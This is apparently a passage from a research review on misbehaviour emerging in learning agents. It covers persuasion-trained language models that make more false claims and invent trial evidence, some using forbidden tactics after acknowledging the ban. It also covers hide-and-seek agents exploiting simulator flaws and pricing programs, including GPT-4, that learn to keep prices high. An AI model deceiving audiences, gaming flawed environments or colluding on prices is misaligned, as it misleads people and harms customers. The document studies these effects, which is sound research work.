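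For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. In the simpler form of training, the model learned to produce messages like the winner. In a second form, text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task for false or harmful content.

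The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | False or misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
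| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased for both models. But Llama's posts became more accurate while gaining readers, so content can gain an audience without becoming less accurate.

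The study's best-known figures are relative increases, which makes them sound more dramatic. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, for example, was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The summary's election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from different models.

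Qwen's sales pitches are the weakest evidence that misleading customers helped the model win. In the simpler form of training, misrepresentation rose by 57%, but that was only about five more pitches in 1,024, and the model won almost exactly half of its contests against its untrained self. People agreed with 18 of the 20 GPT-4o verdicts on sales pitches that they checked, but that sample is too small for measuring something this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged even one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors could account for most of the misrepresentation it found in the untrained model's pitches.

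Some of the false statements look like salesmanship. One pitch described a watch case as made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. Others look more like slips. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78, a change that seems unlikely to have attracted more readers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personality. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training therefore increased persuasiveness more consistently than it reduced honesty. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925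 comparisons (56%).

El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, in which competitors respond to each other's dishonesty by going further. Their experiment tested only part of that process. The model learned from contests between two of its own messages, and no rival company adapted to its success. The simulated audience also had no way to check facts, whereas real customers might discover a false claim and punish the company for it. The results are compatible with deception in the functional sense, particularly in Qwen's social media posts, where success and false claims rose together. But the researchers did not test whether the false claims won the contests, or whether the models could tell that the claims were false.

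### Whether a model knows that its claims are false

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested both points in a different task and found a much larger effect. Two small versions of Qwen3 played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger language model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for using the correct format.

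Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction, which began at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger model raised it by 37. After training, both models raised it by an average of 86 points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet, although they had not trained on those tasks.

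Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each case. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, and the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. The behaviour roughly fits the three signs of functional deception that Chen and colleagues propose, in that it increased under a reward for persuasion, recurred across cases and tasks, and went along with changes in the juror's belief. However, the link with belief change is only a correlation, and the same language model was used both as the juror and to identify invented claims.

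To test whether the prosecutors knew their claims were false, Wei and colleagues showed them the evidence and asked whether each invented claim was true. The models judged some of these claims to be true. They made this mistake more often when asked in the middle of the trial, and more often after training than before. The claims they believed were not deception in the intentional sense, which requires that the deceiver not believe the claim.

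A model that recognises false claims may still make them. The researchers trained the prosecutors to spot fabrications, and they became almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as models without that extra training. In other runs the prompt listed the forbidden tactics, and a model sometimes acknowledged the list in its written reasoning, then used one of them anyway. This comes closer to intentional deception than anything in the robot experiments, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour. It can also omit an intention, which may partly explain why *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed intent behind any of 131 false claims by competing business agents.

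Changing the reward worked better than improving the models' knowledge. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic, these tactics fell by more than half, and coercion fell more than false or distorted claims. But the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter during training. Models first trained on honest arguments written by a stronger model did better on both counts.

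## Learning agents that share a virtual world

The Facebook negotiator practised against a partner that did not change, and in the experiment with simulated fish only one of the ten learned. When several agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others that are adapting to it. Researchers have put such agents into simple video games to see whether they share, fight or use up the resources they depend on. The best-known of these experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used small neural networks that started untrained.

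### Why several learners are harder to analyse than one

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. An agent that learns alone in a world with fixed rules can be guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Q-learning, for example, does so in any finite world, given unlimited time and enough exploration. These guarantees no longer hold when a second agent is also learning.

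Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose between a northern and a southern orchard every day. Each orchard has 10 apples, which the agents split if they both turn up. While B goes north 80% of the time, A averages 6 apples in the north and 9 in the south, so A learns to go south. If B then starts going south 80% of the time, A's average in the south drops to 6, even though A's behavior and the orchards haven't changed.

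Researchers call an environment that shifts in this way non-stationary. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how an agent's expected reward can change while its own policy and the rules of the world stay fixed. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners may therefore never settle, except in a few special settings. Another survey, *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), cites a proof that one standard method, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward, fails to converge in some simple games. Learning can even become chaotic. Many programs make the problem worse by learning from stored experience, because some of it shows how the other agents used to behave.

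*Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) describes a small demonstration with programs that forward data through a network. A program at one node learned faster and performed better when it was the only learner than when a program at another node was also learning. According to both surveys, independent learners can still do well in practice. With so few guarantees either way, researchers mostly have to run the agents to find out how they will perform.

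### Gathering apples and hunting in a pack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two games. In one, Gathering, the agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

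After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at each other most often where apples grew back slowly and a hit kept the rival away for a long time. They mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, a rival did not reduce its harvest, so it had no reason to fight.

Agents with larger neural networks used the beam more. DeepMind's summary of its own experiment, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, adds that they did so however scarce the apples were. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is hard to learn, whereas an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player.

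Their second game, Wolfpack, had the opposite result. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward. The reward is higher when both wolves are close, to reflect that two can better protect the carcass from scavengers. Joint hunting became more common as the researchers raised the reward for a joint capture relative to a lone one, and as they increased the distance at which a partner still counted as present. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Larger networks made the wolves cooperate more, since coordinating with a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone. In these experiments, extra capacity helps agents with whichever strategy is harder to carry out, so more capable agents are not generally more selfish or more cooperative.

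In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, chasing and hitting a rival takes time but leaves the agent more apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to do it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma reverses this timing, because defection brings an immediate gain and later retaliation. This difference explains the apparent conflict with Axelrod's analysis, in which cooperation is stable only if future rounds matter enough, and with *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate because they value the future.

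### A payoff table for a game of movements

None of the eight actions in Gathering is "cooperate" or "defect". An agent cooperates or defects only through a long series of moves, so Leibo and colleagues applied those words to whole policies. They call a game of this kind a sequential social dilemma if its policies produce the payoffs of a social dilemma. They tested for this in four steps:

1. Train some agents where apples are plentiful and hits have brief effects, and others where apples are scarce and hits have lasting effects. The first group rarely fires, so its policies count as cooperative. The second group fires often, so its policies count as defecting.
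2. Choose a version of the game and have the trained policies play it in every pairing.
3. Average the scores to get four payoffs: *R* for two cooperators, *P* for two defectors, *T* for a defector who meets a cooperator, and *S* for that cooperator.
4. Check whether *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and whether there is a motive to defect.

The motive can be greed, when *T* > *R*, or fear, when *P* > *S*. Leibo and colleagues use these standard examples:

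| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. Different versions of Wolfpack produced all three games in the table.

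Reducing a game to a payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can have the same kind of payoff table, yet a larger network makes agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The table also depends on which policies the researchers chose. Because agents can be more or less aggressive, an agent in the full game might have a better option than either policy in the table, so an equilibrium of the table may not be an equilibrium of the game.

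### Hawks and doves at a crossing

Two learners that start out the same can also end up in different roles. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025), two agents crossed a grid of 64 by 64 squares, either head-on or at right angles to each other. They learned from a reward for reaching the far side, a penalty for collisions, and a small penalty for every step.

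Although the two agents faced the same task, one learned to go straight across and the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to the hawk–dove game, a biological model of conflict in which hawks are aggressive and doves give way. The game has the same structure as Chicken.

They rank the payoffs *s* > *a* > *d*, where *s* is for an unobstructed straight crossing, *a* is for avoiding the other agent and *d* is for a collision. If an agent that avoids always gets *a*, the table is:

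| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | *d*, *d* | *s*, *a* |
| **A avoids** | *a*, *s* | *a*, *a* |

Each agent does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does, so there are two Nash equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on the early history of learning. The outcome is unequal but socially optimal. If both agents gave way, they would only waste time, because 2*a* is less than *s* + *a*, whereas in Chicken both players giving way has the highest total payoff. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs ended with one agent giving way to the other, so it is unclear how reliably these roles appear.

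### Learning to exhaust a common resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when harvesting too much now leaves less for everyone later. In the paper's game, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
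|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | Never regrows |
| **1 or 2** | 1% | 100 steps |
| **3 or 4** | 5% | 20 steps |
| **5 or more** | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent gains by picking the last apples in a patch, but nobody can harvest there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam, which earns no points and removes for 25 steps any agent it hits.

An agent learning alone on a small map came close to the best sustainable policy. A group of learners on a larger map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, the agents moved clumsily, and enough apples survived for the patches to recover. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it.

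They then became good enough at harvesting to strip the patches bare. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through each game, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random, which left every one of them worse off.

Recovery began after about 1,500 games. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, they could use the beam to remove a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They gradually began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at once and the patches could regrow. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents kept exhausting the apples.

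In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the others usually depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam but walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. On the map where one region was more fertile, the other agents never caught up. Inequality was much lower on maps with more entrances or no walls.

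Fighting thus saved the apples, but self-interested agents fought too much. Perolat and colleagues compared the payoffs of policies that used the beam and policies that did not. After 3,000 games, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, so universal fighting was the only Nash equilibrium. But the average payoff was highest when seven of the agents did not fight.

Groups of language models can also exhaust a common resource. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, a 2024 simulation designed to test this. To study larger groups, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies in advance, some selfish and some for the collective good. In one game, each player takes either half or all of an equal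 share of the stock. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half a share, but disappears for good if everyone takes a whole one.

The researchers then simulated users who copied the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. In larger groups, this led to mostly selfish populations with low total payoffs, in this game and in two other social dilemmas. The rules of the resource game suggest one reason. When a single player in a full group of four takes a whole share, the stock recovers to only 84% of its maximum. In a group of 64, it recovers to 99%, so the player doubles its take for that round with little damage to the stock.

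### Making independent learners cooperate

Nearly a decade after Gathering, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) still starts from the observation that independent learners fail to cooperate in sequential social dilemmas. The usual remedy is to change the agents' rewards, for example by penalising an agent for receiving more or less than its peers, or by adding the others' rewards to its own. This normally requires each agent to observe the others' rewards.

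*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* removes the need for agents to see each other's rewards by having each agent predict them from the others' behaviour and its own experience. In Clean Up, a game in which somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, agents averse to inequality produced more when they used these predictions than when they saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. However, these agents are no longer self-interested, because other agents' payoffs affect their choices.

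Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got self-interested agents to cooperate by training them with many different partners. Their agents were sequence models, neural networks that can adapt during a game by using its history. This makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can push it towards concessions. Weis and colleagues found that when both agents could push each other this way, the mutual pressure led to cooperation. Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents learned how to respond to a partner whose behaviour was unfamiliar.

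### Hide-and-seek

Competition between learners can also keep producing new behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

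After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers received the opposite. Agents earned nothing for using objects, but they learned to use them in a series of strategies and counter-strategies. The table gives approximate totals from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

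| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| **Seekers chase and hiders run away** | Early in training |
| **Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them** | 25 million |
| **Seekers climb in with ramps** | 100 million |
| **Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them** | 110 million |
| **Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters** | 380 million |
| **Hiders lock all the boxes before building** | 458 million |

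Each strategy gave the other team a reason to change. Hiders had no reason to lock up ramps, for example, until seekers began climbing them. But a counter-strategy did not always restore the reward a team had lost. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

This unplanned outcome differs in kind from the collapse in Perolat's game. One team's gain was always the other's loss, so the two teams could not both lose points. Individual agents also weren't self-interested in the usual sense, because teammates shared their rewards and none could gain at another's expense. Teammates learned to divide the work. Teams of three, for instance, locked 36% more boxes during preparation than a single hider.

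The agents were all copies of one neural network, so they did not learn independently. During training, a second network with information about the whole arena helped evaluate their positions. Without that information, agents trained with the same computing power never got past using ramps. Agents with separate networks reached all six stages but needed more games. The sequence also depended on a varied arena. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages appeared.

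Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. They did not foresee that a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the arena. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it could move the box with it.

Hiders found other exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arena originally had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The designers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents for straying too far. Hiders also learned that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

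The agents sometimes surprised the researchers without exploiting a flaw in the simulator. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and boxed them in.

Agents that start with general knowledge need far less practice. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained model controlled one hider and one seeker, which saw the arena only through generated images and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote advice for later games. Hiders were building shelters within 20 games, and seekers were using ramps within 50. Comparing these results with those from 2019 doesn't directly measure learning speed, because the earlier agents had to discover from nothing how objects behave. The pretrained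 agents already knew what a ramp was for, and their training data may well have included accounts of the original experiment.

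## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

In several of the earlier cases, agents acting in their own interest left their group worse off. Sellers in a market can do the same, because each gains by undercutting the others, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. If the sellers cooperate, they all earn more and their customers pay more. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between sellers, so it is poorly suited to programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

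### Competitive and monopoly prices

Most experiments on this question use versions of one simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round both sellers choose a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is usually

e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

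A seller that raises its price loses some customers but not all of them, because the products are not identical.

If the game lasts one round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 1.473, and each then serves 47% of the customers. This is the competitive price, and economists call any higher price supracompetitive. A single owner of both products would charge 1.925, the monopoly price. Each product would then attract 36% of the customers but earn 51% more profit.

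den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplify the game by allowing only these two prices. Seller 1's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.925** | 0.3375, 0.3375 | 0.1180, 0.3679 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.473** | 0.3679, 0.1180 | 0.2229, 0.2229 |

This pricing problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. By the folk theorem, patient sellers who meet repeatedly could sustain the high price, but a learning program may not reach that outcome.

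### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. In the pricing game, the situation *s* is usually the pair of prices from the previous round. After charging a price *p* and earning a profit *r*, the program finds itself in a new situation *s*′ and updates one estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[*r* + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

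The last term is the highest estimate for any price *p*′ in the new situation. The learning rate is again α, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future profit. If δ is 0, this is the simple rule from the first section.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and there are only two prices. Each price's estimate starts at the total discounted profit it would earn if the rival always chose at random. A profit of *r* in every round is worth 20*r* in total, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on is 20. Against a random rival, the high price earns an average of 0.22775 a round and the low price 0.2954, so their estimates start at 4.555 and 5.908.

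Now suppose both programs charged the high price in the last round and happen to do so again. The estimate for the high price in that situation becomes

0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764

The high price looks better than before, but the low price still looks best, so the program will choose the low price next time unless it experiments. The step changed only one of the program's eight estimates. Two programs that charged the high price forever would each earn a total worth 6.75, compared with 4.46 at the low price, but reaching the high price by trial and error takes many such steps. Because both programs are learning at once, they are not guaranteed to settle.

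### Two programs and a million rounds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs compete by choosing among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program remembered only the previous round, which still left it with 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

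The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and speed at which experimentation faded. They measured how much of the possible gain from monopoly the sellers captured:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The share of the gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% in the one studied most closely. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom as high as a monopolist's. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

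Learning was extremely slow, with sessions in the middle of the range of settings taking 850,000 rounds on average. Den Boer and colleagues point out that with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds contribute less than 0.1% of the total that each program is supposed to maximise. By that measure, the programs gain practically nothing from the high prices they eventually learn.

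During those first 165 rounds, the programs choose almost entirely at random. They still earn about 0.28 a round, more than the competitive profit of 0.22, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random choice would earn about 0.17. Making the programs more patient does not solve the problem either. In the two-price version, the share of runs that ended in an equilibrium with punishment fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

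Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the time scale was an open issue, but noted that profits begin to rise well before learning ends and that a company could first train its program in a simulation. To test how much such training would help, they paired programs that had finished learning with new partners. The share of the monopoly gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. But profits then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

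### What happens after a price cut

Pricing programs may keep prices high simply because they stopped experimenting before discovering that undercutting a rival is profitable. In that case, a better program would undercut its rival and the high prices would disappear. But if the rival would respond in a way that makes a price cut unprofitable, even a very capable seller has a reason not to cut its price. Many economists therefore use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment.

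Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by waiting until learning had ended and then forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. After that, both programs followed the strategies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54. The program that had made the first cut also kept its price low, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered that program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

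Even a mild punishment can be enough to deter undercutting. In the two-price game, a seller that undercuts gains 0.0304 in that round. If both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price, the undercutter loses 0.1146 in the second round, or 0.109 after discounting. Two sellers that play win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that recovered quickly from mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, respond in this way.

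Two other results suggest that the programs had learned more than a habit of charging high prices. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. Most of the extra profit also disappeared when punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish, made only modest gains. Programs with a discount factor of 0.35, which gave little weight to future losses, captured 16% of the monopoly gain, and some of that may have come from rounding in the list of available prices.

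den Boer and colleagues object that the same pattern can appear without a collusive equilibrium. Suppose seller 2 punishes a price cut by seller 1, but seller 1 would not punish a cut by seller 2. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price, both prices can fall and recover just as Calvano and colleagues describe. Yet seller 2 could profit by undercutting at any time and has merely failed to learn this.

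In the researchers' own runs of the two-price game, 41% ended with both programs playing win-stay, lose-shift, and another 2.4% with both playing a strategy that punishes forever. In about 53% of runs, the programs' strategies did not form an equilibrium. Prices were still high about 75% of the time, so some high prices occurred without an equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues had checked for equilibrium more directly, by calculating each program's best response to the other. In the main setting, both programs played a best response in about half of the sessions and came close in most of the others. In an equilibrium with prices that high, something must make undercutting unprofitable, so punishment seems to be real in many of the sessions, though probably not in all.

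The result also depends on how the programs learn. When den Boer and colleagues made the programs' experimentation fade a hundred times faster, the share of two-price runs that ended in an equilibrium with punishment fell from 46% to 1%. They also cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs reached competitive prices when they took account of what other prices would have earned.

Calvano and colleagues found that two sellers still captured 76% of the monopoly gain when one had half the other's costs, but both ran the same program. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that rivals would have to adopt the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices, even though a simple alternative earns more. Companies would probably need an agreement to do this, and such an agreement is already illegal.

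### German petrol stations

Some evidence comes from real markets rather than simulations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. If the software simply judged demand better, one might expect a station to benefit from adopting it alone.

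The study is less informative about how the margins rose. Companies seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so it is unclear whether the stations' programs learned to punish price cuts as the simulated ones did. Software can also raise prices in other ways. Lee cites a study by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rose when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology.

### High prices without an instruction to collude

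Large language models avoid slow learning because they come with general knowledge and can start setting prices at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, an agent's prompt included its production cost, the notes it had written for itself in the previous round, and its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds. The prompt left out the formula for demand and the fact that the competitor was a program.

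The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and never suggested that they cooperate, retaliate or avoid price wars. They compared two versions of the prompt. The first repeated that profit was important and warned the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

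The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds. Over the last 50 rounds, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, some of them above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder about lower prices contained nothing new to the agents, since those with the first prompt consistently answered yes when asked whether undercutting usually increases sales. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

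One possible explanation is that the agents were avoiding price wars, which those with the first prompt wrote about more often in their notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The agent set a substantially higher price than before. Notes about undercutting led to a lower price. But only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

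The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, and the effect faded over several rounds. This pattern resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found, and was stronger with the first prompt. The latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

DeepSeek-V3.1 kept prices lower than GPT-4 did when Garra (2026) repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the prompt's wording therefore carried over to DeepSeek-V3.1 more reliably than the high prices did.

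Garra then tested three ways to lower prices and found that changing the agents' incentives or the market worked better than warning them. A warning in the prompt reduced the high prices but did not eliminate them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered prices even more.

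### What the model sees

The prices a language model sets depend on its instructions and on choices about what information it receives, how often it acts and in what form it answers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues varied these choices in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), mostly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

They began with a market in which collusion should be difficult. The two products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer, and if the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers equally. Each product cost 0.10 to make, customers would pay up to 0.36, and prices between 0.10 and about 0.126 counted as competitive.

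Seven standard learning programs competed in every possible pairing, including against themselves, for ten million rounds. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The main exception was UCB, a program that favours prices whose profit is still uncertain. Two copies of it kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the maximum.

Q-learning was not among the seven programs. Calvano and colleagues had found that their Q-learners captured more than 77% of the monopoly gain even when the products were identical, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter a great deal. Learning to maximise total reward over time is not enough to explain high prices, because a program called PPO also does this and priced competitively in five of its seven pairings.

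The language models produced both kinds of outcome. In one setup, based on a design by Fish and colleagues, each model saw all recent prices, including its rival's, and set one price every round. When two of these models competed as sellers, customers kept only 15% of the surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what the product cost to make.

In another design, the model received only a summary of how its own past prices had performed. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program drew prices at random using those probabilities. When two of these sellers competed, prices fell to near cost and customers kept 95% of the surplus.

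To find out which of these differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with differentiated products and changed the first design a little at a time. They ran each version five times.

| Change to the first design | Resulting prices |
|---|---|
| **None** | Near the monopoly price |
| **Probabilities instead of a single price** | Near the monopoly price |
| **Rival's prices hidden, or past rounds summarised** | About half as far above the competitive price |
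| **Rival's prices hidden and past rounds summarised** | Lower still |
| **All of these changes, with a decision every 50 rounds** | 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price |

The information a model received affected its prices much more than whether it named one price or several. The models' notes followed the same pattern. When a model could see full histories that included its rival's prices, 96% to 99% of its notes discussed the rival, including how to avoid a price war. When it saw summaries instead and its rival's prices were hidden, only 3% to 6% did, and most notes were about which prices had sold well. A model's notes may not reflect how it chose its price, but here the notes and the prices support the same explanation.

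Hiding rivals' prices would not reliably protect customers, though. Bichler and colleagues also paired a seller of the first design with one that saw summaries and assigned probabilities in every round. When both could see each other's prices, the first seller ended up charging the maximum price of 0.36. The second usually matched that price but undercut it by one small step in about a third of the last 100 rounds, which earned it 66% of the profit.

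When the second seller could not see its rival's prices, it inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Prices then rose and fell in cycles and averaged 0.26, which is lower but still far above the competitive range. The researchers ran each of these pairings only once, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

Companies may have good reason to adopt a language model even if it does not raise prices. Across 2,000 rounds, the design that acted every 25 rounds took 71% to 72% of the profit against each of four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Once several sellers have adopted language models for this reason, prices depend on how those models respond to one another.

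### Sellers with different aims, information and models

Most of these experiments paired identical programs, but real competitors are likely to use different ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) examined several such differences using DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period, and they varied how much of its competitors' past prices it could see.

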